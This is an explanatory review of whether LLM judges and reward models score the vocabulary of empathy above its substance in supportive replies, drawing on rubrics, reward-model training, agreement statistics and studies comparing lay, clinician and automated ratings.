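# Do Automated Judges Reward the Vocabulary of Empathy over Its Substance?

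## Automated judges, reward models and what makes a reply empathic

An automated judge is a language model prompted to score a reply or choose the better of two. Developers train a reward model on preferences to give each reply a score, then use it to train a language model to write replies that score higher. Researchers now apply both kinds of grader to replies written for people in distress, largely because expert reviewers are slow and expensive. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 134 studies that used automated judges: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Eighteen of them concerned mental and behavioural health.

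Supportive replies are hard for automated graders to score because empathy has familiar wording. The vocabulary of empathy consists of phrases that signal care and could be said to almost anyone, such as "that sounds really hard". The substance of empathy is an accurate understanding of the person's situation and a response that fits what they need. Many good replies contain both. The problem arises if a grader rewards the phrases whether or not the reply shows that understanding.

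### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains the person's message, one or two replies, and a rubric, meaning the written criteria the judge applies. Of the 134 studies Li and colleagues examined, 132 relied on prompting and only ten trained the judge further. The most common judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, used in 34 studies, so much of the evidence concerns models that are now several generations old.

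In the simplest format, the judge reads one reply and returns one score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge explain its reasoning, then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, describe a refinement called G-Eval, in which the judge first drafts its own evaluation steps. The final score accounts for the probability the model assigned to each possible rating, so a reply can score between 3 and 4.

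In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used the single-score format to rate counselling replies from 1 to 5 on each of seven attributes. Their rubric defines "empathy" as the degree of emotional warmth, validation and concern that the reply expresses. A separate attribute, "understanding", covers how accurately the reply reflects the user's emotional experience and mental state. A judge that gives a warm but vacuous reply 5 for empathy is therefore applying the rubric correctly. Before attributing a preference for empathic vocabulary to a judge, one has to check whether it comes from the rubric.

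Pairwise judges see two replies and pick one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known prompt for such judges, written for MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the replies. It also allows a tie. Telling a judge to ignore order and length does not guarantee that it will, and Li and colleagues list preferences for the first answer and for the longer one among judges' known faults. The usual remedy for the order effect is to judge each pair twice, once in each order.

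A checklist breaks the verdict into small questions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge answers each check Yes or No, and by default an output passes only if every answer is Yes. The paper reports the share of correct outputs that pass separately from the share of flawed outputs that fail. This matters because a judge that passed everything would score perfectly on correct outputs but catch no flaws. A checklist also shifts much of the responsibility from the judge to whoever wrote the checks. If no check concerns the person's actual situation, even careful answers will not show whether the reply reflects an understanding of it.

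### How a reward model learns from pairs

A standard reward model has no rubric. It learns from preference data, which are pairs of replies to the same message, each pair carrying a label for the one a rater preferred. In the usual recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, $r$, for a whole reply. The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

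$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 for a pair in which the model scores the preferred reply two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores that reply two points lower.

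The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would change no preference, so neither a reward of 7 nor a high average reward means anything by itself.

The formula also doesn't record why the rater chose a reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the response the rater used on the sampled examples. If the preferred replies in a dataset contain "I'm so sorry" more often than the rejected ones, the model can lower its penalty by rewarding the phrase, even if the raters were responding to something else that tended to come with it. Common practice also discards the strength of each preference, so slight and strong preferences count equally. The rater may itself be an automated judge, in which case the reward model is trained to reproduce that judge's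 tendencies, which then influence any assistant developers train against the reward model.

### What counts as empathy in a written reply

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studies empathic communication rather than whether a chatbot has empathy, a question that quickly leads to others about inner states. It defines empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions, experiences and perspectives, with the goal of making them feel understood. Raters can look for a question, a paraphrase or a dismissal in the text without deciding what the writer felt. The writer's goal is the only part of the definition that a transcript does not show, and Kumar and colleagues warn that questions about intentions invite guesswork.

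Psychologists commonly divide empathy into affective and cognitive kinds. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels and showing it as warmth, compassion or concern. Cognitive empathy is understanding what the person is going through and communicating that understanding to them. This division is different from the one between vocabulary and substance. "I know exactly how you feel" has the form of cognitive empathy but may rest on no understanding, and a brief expression of concern about the right thing can be substantive.

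Many measurements of empathy don't separate warmth from understanding. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets, most of them built to measure empathy or something close to it. One dataset, of condolences on Reddit, started from a theory with six dimensions but combined them all into a single rating. Lahnala and colleagues also trained models on one task and adapted them to another. Starting with a task whose labels named specific components of empathy more often improved performance on the second task, and less often harmed it, than starting with a task that had looser labels. The models were small text classifiers, but the lesson carries over to automated judges, whose score of 4 out of 5 for empathy may reflect warmth, understanding, or an unspecified mixture of both.

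Validating someone means telling them that their feelings are understandable, as in "It makes sense that you're hurt." Endorsement goes further, by agreeing with their account of what happened or who is to blame. A reply that says "she was wrong to say that" endorses the account, though its writer has heard only one side. Existing coding schemes do not always separate the two. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) used an established scheme that defines validation as affirming a perspective as reasonable, and a perspective can include a view about who is at fault. Two human annotators barely agreed on when to apply the label, with a kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) of 0.16.

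EPITOME was an early attempt to score the parts of empathy in text separately. Sharma, Miner and colleagues presented it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales designed for face-to-face therapy, and used the resulting framework to label about 10,000 exchanges from peer-support forums. Annotators rate each of three mechanisms of empathy as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples below all reply to a post from someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

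| Mechanism | What it covers | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asking about feelings and experiences not stated in the post | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

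A reply that only gives advice or facts scores zero on every part of the scheme. The scheme improves on a single number because it gives cognitive empathy two separate marks, but its levels mostly track how explicit a reply is. "I feel really sad for you" earns full marks without saying anything about the person, and Sharma and colleagues treat "That must be terrible" as a strong interpretation. Annotators read each reply beside the post it answers, but no level requires the reply to be right about the person. Interpretations are also harder to score consistently. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed far more closely on explorations.

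### Two replies to one message

This message and the replies to it are invented for illustration. Someone writes, "My dad moved into a care home on Monday. My sister says I dumped him there. I drive over after work and then just sit in the car park."

The warm, generic reply reads: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. That sounds incredibly hard, and whatever you are feeling right now is completely valid. Please be gentle with yourself and take things one day at a time. You are stronger than you know, and you don't have to face this alone."

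The plain, specific reply reads: "It sounds as if your sister's remark is what keeps you in the car. Are you dreading the sight of him in there, or dreading that he will say the same thing? If it's that, you could phone him tonight and find out before you next drive over."

Both replies have 48 words, so length cannot separate them. The warm reply would suit a redundancy or a divorce equally well, while the plain reply fits hardly any message but this one. Specificity is a checkable sign of substance, but it doesn't make the plain reply correct. Its guess about the sister may be wrong, the father may be too ill to talk on the phone, and some people would want a kind word before a question.

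Under a plausible EPITOME coding, the warm reply and the plain reply both total 4, so the total doesn't distinguish them. The warm reply gets 2 for emotional reaction, 2 for interpretation (for "that sounds incredibly hard"), and 0 for exploration. The plain reply gets 0 for emotional reaction and 2 for each of the others.

A single-score judge sees only one of these replies at a time. To mark the warm one down, it would have to check each sentence against the message and notice that none depends on anything the person wrote. A judge that searches for errors may miss this, because nothing in the reply looks like one. A pairwise judge can detect the difference more easily, because only one reply mentions the car and the sister, but it still has to treat that as more important than the difference in tenderness, which is just as visible. A checklist judge's result depends on its checks. The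 warm reply passes "Does the reply acknowledge the person's feelings?" but fails "Does the reply respond to something only this person described?"

A reward model learns to score replies only from its training pairs. If raters preferred a specific reply to a merely tender one in many of those pairs, the model's scores may reflect that preference. If raters usually preferred tenderness, or if the tender replies were usually also the specific ones, the pairs provided little training signal for distinguishing the two qualities.

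### What would count as evidence

The most direct way to test whether judges reward vocabulary over substance is to change one and hold the other fixed. One test adds "That sounds incredibly hard" to the plain reply to see whether its score rises. Another removes substance but keeps the tone, replacing "your sister's remark" with "everything that has happened" and the phone call with "a small step". If the score doesn't change after this second edit, the judge was not using the details that were removed.

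Removing substance from a reply gives a clearer result than adding a warm sentence. Warmth is a legitimate part of empathy, so a clinician may also rate the reply modestly higher for a kind sentence, and the fair comparison is with human ratings of the same edit. The added sentence also makes the reply longer. A careful experiment therefore includes a version with a neutral sentence of equal length, to separate the effect of warmth from that of length.

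How often a judge agrees with human raters on natural replies is weaker evidence in either direction. Warmth and understanding often occur together in these replies, so a judge that tracked only warmth could still agree with clinicians most of the time. Disagreement can have many causes besides vocabulary, including a vague rubric and raters who differ among themselves.

High scores are even weaker evidence that a judge rewards empathic vocabulary over substance, because the judge may be lenient and add a point to every reply, including the plain one. Leniency is the amount by which a judge's average score exceeds that of human raters. A uniform increase like this affects the standard agreement statistics in different ways.

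### Ranking alike, scoring a point apart

Suppose a clinician scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The clinician and the judge rank the replies identically but never give the same score, because the judge is one point more lenient on each reply.

Weighted kappa measures agreement on an ordered scale, with a correction for chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, explain the steps. Each disagreement gets a weight that grows with the distance between the two ratings, either in proportion to the distance (linear weights) or to its square (quadratic weights). The analyst then compares the observed disagreement with what would arise if each rater kept their own mix of high and low scores but handed them out at random:

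$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed weighted disagreement}}{\text{weighted disagreement expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. In the example, the squared difference is 1 for every reply. Pairing every clinician score with every judge score gives an average squared difference of 3.5, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

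The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) starts from the variation in the scores, and compares the part that reflects real differences between replies with the total. Its consistency version concerns ranking and ignores a constant offset between raters. Its absolute-agreement version counts the offset as error. In the notation that Badawi and colleagues use, with $n$ replies and $k$ raters:

$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{MSR - MSE}{MSR + (k-1)MSE}$$

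$$\text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{MSR - MSE}{MSR + (k-1)MSE + \frac{k}{n}(MSC - MSE)}$$

$MSR$ measures how much the replies differ from one another, $MSC$ measures how much the raters' averages differ, and $MSE$ measures the remaining variation. In the example, they are 3.33, 2 and 0 respectively. Consistency is therefore 3.33/3.33 = 1, the maximum, and absolute agreement is 3.33/(3.33 + 1), or about 0.77.

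| Statistic for the same eight ratings | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

The same pair of raters can therefore look worse than chance or flawless, depending on the statistic. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise reporting both forms of ICC when consistency is higher than absolute agreement, because the gap indicates a systematic offset. Which form matters more depends on the use. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that an offset is acceptable to someone who wants only the highest- and lowest-rated items, but not to someone who selects everything above a fixed score. Absolute agreement also depends on how much the replies differ.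 If the clinician's scores had been 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the judge's 4, 4, 5 and 5, the offset would still be one point, but the narrower spread would lower absolute agreement to 0.40.

The lenient judge in the example ranks the replies in the same order as the clinician, so its higher scores are not evidence that it favors warm phrases. A judge can also get the order wrong without being lenient. If the clinician gives the warm reply 2 and the plain reply 4, and a judge gives them 4 and 2, both average 3, so the judge's leniency is zero even though it reverses the clinician's order.

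Averaging can hide such reversals. Badawi and colleagues average each system's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating either ICC. This makes the estimates more stable, but it means they measure how well judges rank whole systems. A judge could do well and still misorder many pairs of replies if its mistakes cancelled out across the conversations.

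## How lay readers and clinicians rate supportive replies

People also tend to rate chatbot replies as more empathetic than replies written by people. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of such comparisons. In one, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. An automated judge that prefers the chatbot's reply may therefore just be agreeing with human readers. Whether that is a fault depends on what those readers respond to and which readers the judge is supposed to match.

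### The 2023 comparison with physicians

In the best-known of these comparisons, now mainly of historical interest, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 patient questions that physicians had already answered on Reddit's AskDocs forum. Health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to a systematic review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. The review pooled four studies with comparable empathy ratings and found an average advantage for AI of about one standard deviation.

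The chatbot's replies were also about four times as long. The news site Quartz gives medians of 211 words for the chatbot and 52 for the physicians, and attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference. That is plausible, since a short reply can come across as indifferent. But the medians don't show that length caused the higher ratings, because the two sets of replies differed in many other ways.

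Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, looked at some of those other differences in 65 of the original pairs. They recruited 1,454 lay raters online, and each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and scored the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 and the physicians' 2.60, so lay readers shared the health professionals' preference.

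Research assistants who did not know who had written the replies also scored them for 13 features, each on a three-point scale. The chatbot's replies scored higher than the physicians' on validation (1.81 against 1.19), reassurance (1.75 against 1.46), and personalised, active listening (2.41 against 1.56). The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, where the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11.

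Replies with more "relationship-oriented" features received higher empathy ratings. However, these features combine validation, reassurance and praise with personalised listening, so the result can't show whether readers were rewarding kind phrases or attention to the patient. It is also only a correlation. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked the patient for more information, so their sample provides little evidence about how readers value questions.

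Readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply also influenced these ratings. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 among readers who believed a physician had written them and 3.30 among readers who believed a chatbot had. The physicians' replies showed a similar difference, averaging 2.58 and 2.33. A judge that sees only the text is given no author label, so its scores could differ from human ratings for a reason unrelated to the reply's quality.

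### Ten tactics and one template

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared human and AI replies without putting the human writers at a disadvantage on length. In their first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 of these posts. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while Llama's averaged 147 and Qwen's 166.

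Five hundred online raters who did not know who wrote each reply still preferred the AI replies. On a five-point empathy scale, the human replies averaged 3.71, and those from the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length may have helped the chatbot in 2023, but AI replies can evidently get higher empathy ratings without it.

Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten "tactics" that annotators can mark in the text of a reply. They then searched for a sequence of tactics that fitted as many AI replies as possible.

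| Tactic | Example | Place in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" | Opening, encouragement |
| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" | Opening, advice |
| Validation | "You're not overreacting" | Opening, encouragement |
| Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" | After the opening, encouragement |
| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" | Advice |
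| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" | Advice |
| Reappraisal | "That was out of your control" | Encouragement |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" | None |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" | None |
| Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" | None |

The template consists of paraphrasing and validation, often after an expression of sympathy, followed by alternating passages of advice and encouragement. A shorter reply that stops partway through this sequence still counts as a match if all of it fits.

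In the first study, this template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human replies. When it matched an AI reply, it covered 85% to 92% of the tactics in that reply. The human figure may be slightly inflated, because Gueorguieva and colleagues could not rule out that some of the human writers had used AI.

A second study tested the template on 2,962 replies from newer versions of the three models and 1,000 highly upvoted Reddit comments, none of which had been used to design it. That brought the totals to 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones. The template matched 60% to 83% of each model's replies but only 6.4% of the Reddit comments. Much of that difference probably reflects how people write on Reddit, where 68% of the comments included a personal story. The template has no place for one, so a story near the start prevents a match.

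The figures from the second study are also rougher, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the tactics. Its average F1 score against the human annotations from the first study was 0.70, and its score for the validation tactic was only 0.59. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and a perfect score is 1.

In the invented example of the father in the care home, the warm, generic reply fits the whole template because it expresses sympathy, mentions that "you're going through this", validates, advises and encourages. The plain, specific reply does not fit because it goes straight from a paraphrase to a question.

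But a reply can fit the template without being empty. One that accurately paraphrased the sister's remark, validated the hurt and then suggested the phone call would fit just as well. The template shows whether a reply contains a paraphrase, not whether the paraphrase is accurate or specific. In an example written for the automated tagger, even "you're going through that" counts as paraphrasing. The models paraphrased in at least 95% of their replies, but that figure doesn't measure how often they had understood the person.

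The study also does not show that the template causes the high ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their work as descriptive, and they did not design it to find the most effective template. The AI replies were more templated and better liked, but they may have differed from the human replies in other ways that readers noticed, such as fluency. The instructions also differed, since the people wrote as a close friend of the poster and the models wrote as a peer supporter. The raters scored only the replies in the first study, so the high match rates in the second cannot be compared with empathy ratings. Controlled edits that rearranged or removed tactics would test the template's effect directly.

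### Therapists as readers and as writers

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where therapists reply. Each rater saw three questions, each with two unlabeled answers, one from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The public rated the AI answers higher on every measure, including clarity, encouragement and respect.

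The therapists also tended to favour the AI replies, even when rating whether an answer was professionally acceptable. This evidence is weaker because so few therapists took part. All 18 of Wang and colleagues' comparisons of the therapists' ratings favoured AI at the usual 5% level, but only three, all for Gemini, passed the stricter threshold that corrects for multiple comparisons. The result is reasonable evidence that therapists do not automatically find AI replies lacking, though it is weak evidence of how strongly they prefer them.

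The AI answers were longer and more positive in tone than the therapists', and they contained more hedging words. Some of the extra hedging may come from the extra length, because the comparison used the number of hedging words per answer. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any of these features caused the higher ratings. The therapists' answers also came from a public message board and may not represent what the therapists would say to a client.

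Liking an answer also didn't always mean wanting help from its source. About three-quarters of the public said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. A score for one written reply leaves out much of what people want from support, including someone accountable for it.

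Not every group of clinicians prefers the AI version. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, 30 health professionals rated written explanations for empathy. They gave a score of at least 4 to about 43% of the explanations written by physicians alone, about 42% of those written by AI alone, and 85% of the AI drafts that physicians revised.

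Therapists' writing can also score poorly with the people it is meant to help. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected advice for someone who had received an abusive message online. The advice came from 216 mental health professionals, 604 people without such training, and four language models. A new group of 431 people then imagined receiving the message and rated three replies, one each from a professional, a non-expert and GPT-4o.

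On emotional validation, scored from 1 to 7, the professionals averaged 4.07, the non-experts 4.38 and GPT-4o 5.25. The gap between the professionals and the non-experts was small, and the two groups did not differ significantly on perspective-taking. Bergner and colleagues suggest that professional norms may favour understanding and problem-solving over explicit validation. The instructions may also explain the gap, because the professionals wrote as if to a patient and the non-experts as if to a friend, and people are usually warmer with friends. The comparison also rests on only 18 of the professionals' replies.

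Bergner and colleagues adjusted for the length of the replies, and the results did not change. But they had picked replies of typical length for each kind of writer, so length and writer were closely linked, and the adjustment could do little to separate their effects. The template study, where replies were similar in length, is better evidence that AI replies do not need to be longer to be rated higher.

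Before collecting human ratings, Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 3,652 replies for the same qualities, also from 1 to 7. The table compares GPT-4o's average scores with those of the human recipients, who rated a sample of 54 replies. GPT-4o was the only AI writer in that sample.

| Writer | Validation, scored by GPT-4o | Validation, rated by people | Perspective-taking, scored by GPT-4o | Perspective-taking, rated by people |
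|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 5.92 | 5.25 | 5.86 | 4.95 |
| Non-experts | 2.60 | 4.38 | 2.33 | 4.11 |
| Professionals | 2.44 | 4.07 | 2.64 | 4.23 |

GPT-4o and the recipients both rated the AI replies above the professionals', but the gap was much wider in GPT-4o's ratings. On validation, GPT-4o scored the AI replies 3.5 points higher, while the recipients scored them 1.2 points higher. Most of the difference came from GPT-4o's lower scores for the professionals, and the rest from its higher scores for the AI replies. The prompt may have contributed, because it also instructed GPT-4o to extract validating and emotional language from each reply, which directs attention to wording. GPT-4o had also written some of the replies it scored.

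Lay readers rate AI text higher than human text on some kinds of empathy but not others. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments with advice for a friend facing a possible break-up. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had found them especially human-sounding. In the first experiment, 641 readers rated GPT-4's texts higher for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and for seeming motivated to engage with the friend. Ratings of whether the author seemed to have felt something similar did not differ significantly.

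This counts against the idea that a pleasant tone simply raises every score. But readers were asked whether the author *seemed* to detect the friend's feelings, and only the friend could know whether the author was right. Scores also varied between readers. After Festor and colleagues controlled for whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the text, differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variation in this score, and differences between texts for 22%.

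### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

If lay readers are so easily pleased, clinicians are the natural benchmark for automated judges, but only if they broadly agree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered each one.

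The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written which reply. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. For empathy it was 0.204. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable, but the ICC for empathy was still only 0.435.

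The psychiatrists disagreed partly because some scored more strictly than others. Their average empathy scores were 4.19, 3.65 and 2.94, and this form of the ICC counts such differences as error, so the low ICC doesn't mean that they ranked the replies almost at random. On the AI's limits, however, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2, which left little ranking to compare with the others'.

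In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their scores. The most generous asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it could not. The second worried about replies so cold or generic that the person would close the chat and not try again. The strictest stressed cultural context, and gave high marks on the AI's limits only when the reply told users outright that they were talking to an AI. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies, and that more training on the rubric would not remove them.

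The interviews support that conclusion better than one of the statistics does. Jafari and colleagues describe the strictest psychiatrist as consistent because this rater gave the lowest marks for quality and the highest on the two harm scales, which they take to mean more danger. But in the rubric printed with the paper, a 5 on those scales means no harm. By that rubric, the strictest psychiatrist rated the replies safer than the other two raters did, but also less empathetic. A psychiatrist could hold that view, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

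The rubric gave some weight to wording. A reply could earn 4 out of 5 for empathy with several validating statements and some reassurance. Stock phrases such as "I hear you" counted against a reply only on the active listening scale, which placed them at level 2. The psychiatrists agreed most on that scale, but their agreement was still poor (0.295).

Other panels have agreed far more closely. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, which concerned questions from autistic patients in China, the evaluators' ICC for empathy was 0.863. Those evaluators rated replies from physicians, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot, while the psychiatrists saw only chatbot replies. These may have varied less, which would lower the ICC and could explain some of the difference. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole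 profession. Still, their results show that expert agreement can be very low even after careful preparation, so a study that uses clinicians as its standard should report how closely they agreed.

### What a judge can be blamed for

An automated judge that prefers a warm, templated reply to a curt human one agrees with most lay readers and at least some therapists. Its preference is right if the aim is to predict which replies people will like. But using those ratings as the standard is the first mistake when looking for replies that show an understanding of the person, particularly because lay raters can miss it when a reply endorses one side of a quarrel. The same applies to a reward model trained on such readers' preferences.

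GPT-4o's scores for the harassment replies agreed in direction with the recipients' ratings, but its gap between AI and professional writers on validation was about three times as large. The two sets of scores covered different samples, so the exact ratio means little. Still, a judge that turns a moderate human preference into an overwhelming one introduces an error, and checking only which writer scored higher would not reveal it.

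When experts disagree, the size of a judge's error depends on which expert it is compared with. Suppose an automated judge's empathy scores for the 360 replies averaged 4.19. That average would match the most generous psychiatrist's, exceed the panel's by 0.6 points, and exceed the strictest psychiatrist's by 1.25. Calling the judge lenient would unfairly favor the stricter psychiatrists' ratings. It would also be unfair to expect the judge to reach an ICC of 0.8 with any one of these psychiatrists, when their ICC with one another was about 0.2.

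Some faults in an automated judge are clear even when experts disagree. A judge is unreliable if it picks a different winner when the two replies swap places. Controlled edits also avoid much of the disagreement, because each rater scores the same reply before and after the change, so constant differences in strictness cancel out. If all three psychiatrists lowered their scores when an edit removed every detail about the person, and the judge did not, the judge would be wrong by each psychiatrist's standards.

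## Judges' overall scores and choices compared with human ratings

Badawi and colleagues had four automated judges and three human experts score the same 10,000 replies. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 messages from people seeking counselling, each with one reply from the source data and nine from language models. The judges were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the experts had graduate or professional training in psychiatry. Each judge gave every reply seven scores from 1 to 5, or 70,000 scores in total. The experts together gave the same number, without knowing who had written the replies.

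The experts spent 5 to 10 minutes on each set of ten replies, or 30 to 60 seconds per reply. Badawi and colleagues put the total at 80 to 170 hours, about enough for one pass through the 1,000 conversations, so probably only one expert scored each reply. Because psychiatrists can agree very poorly about empathy, part of any gap between an automated judge and these scores will come from the individual expert.

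### Leniency on empathy and on understanding

All four judges were lenient on empathy, and much less so on understanding.

| Judge | Experts' average, empathy | Judge's leniency, empathy | Experts' average, understanding | Judge's leniency, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | +0.82 | 4.47 | +0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | +0.70 | 4.48 | +0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | +0.64 | 4.51 | +0.03 |
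| o4-mini | 3.99 | +0.58 | 4.48 | +0.30 |

The experts' averages differ slightly between rows because Badawi and colleagues left out replies from each judge's own model family. Every judge except Gemini scored empathy the most leniently of the seven attributes. Gemini was slightly more lenient on helpfulness (+0.75) than on empathy.

The rubric's empathy score concerns expressed warmth, which makes it close to a score for vocabulary, while its understanding score concerns accuracy and is closer to a score for substance. In the scoring guide that Badawi and colleagues gave to both experts and judges, a 5 for empathy means that the reply "fully acknowledges and validates". This difference between the scores may seem to suggest that warm language swayed the judges, but it does not establish that.

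But the scale stops at 5. The experts' average for understanding was already about 4.5, so even a judge that gave every reply full marks could exceed it by only half a point. On empathy, the same judge could exceed the experts by a full point. A fairer comparison divides each judge's leniency by the room that the experts' average left below 5. For GPT-4o, this gives:

$$\text{Empathy: } \frac{0.817}{5 - 3.958} = 78\% \qquad \text{Understanding: } \frac{0.349}{5 - 4.472} = 66\%$$

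The table shows the same calculation for the other judges and adds informativeness, which the rubric defines as how useful and relevant the reply's suggestions are.

| Judge | Empathy | Understanding | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 66% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 76% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 6% | Stricter than the experts |
| o4-mini | 58% | 58% | Stricter than the experts |

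Correcting for the ceiling removes most of the contrast between empathy and understanding for three of the four judges, and reverses it for Gemini. Only Claude clearly scored empathy more generously than understanding. The correction is rough because the ceiling limits each reply's score separately, and an average doesn't show how many replies already had the top score. Even so, it shows that a ceiling effect could produce much of the difference in the raw figures.

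A ceiling effect can't explain the difference between empathy and informativeness. The experts' averages for the two attributes were almost the same, at around 4, so the judges had about as much room to score above the experts on one as on the other. They exceeded the experts' scores by far more on empathy, and two of them scored informativeness lower than the experts did. MentalAlign-70k therefore supports the narrow claim that these judges overrated how warm the replies were more than how informative they were.

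The experts' scores also make it less likely that warm phrases were hiding a lack of understanding. On average, the experts rated the replies half a point higher for understanding than for empathy. Badawi and colleagues print the scores for one conversation, with someone who worries constantly and feels self-conscious about their weight. The expert gave all ten replies a 5 for understanding but gave seven of them a 3 for empathy. GPT-4o gave nine of the ten a 5 for both. In this case, the judge and the expert both rated the replies highly for understanding but differed on their warmth.

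### Good rankings of systems, large errors on single replies

The intraclass correlations in MentalAlign-70k fit the pattern of a lenient judge that ranks well. On empathy, the four judges' consistency with the experts ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, while absolute agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. On understanding, three judges' consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.87. Gemini's was only 0.36, probably because it gave most replies close to full marks, so its scores varied little. The judges therefore ranked systems at least as well on empathy as on understanding.

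These statistics are uncertain because they compare only nine averages, one for each language model. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89. The judges also misranked at least one model. Across all seven attributes, the experts put Claude 3.5 Haiku seventh of nine, with an average of 4.18, and the judges put it fourth, with 4.80. Bias by Claude 3.7 Sonnet towards a related model cannot be the only cause, because the other three judges gave Haiku averages between 4.70 and 4.87. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct this ranking error.

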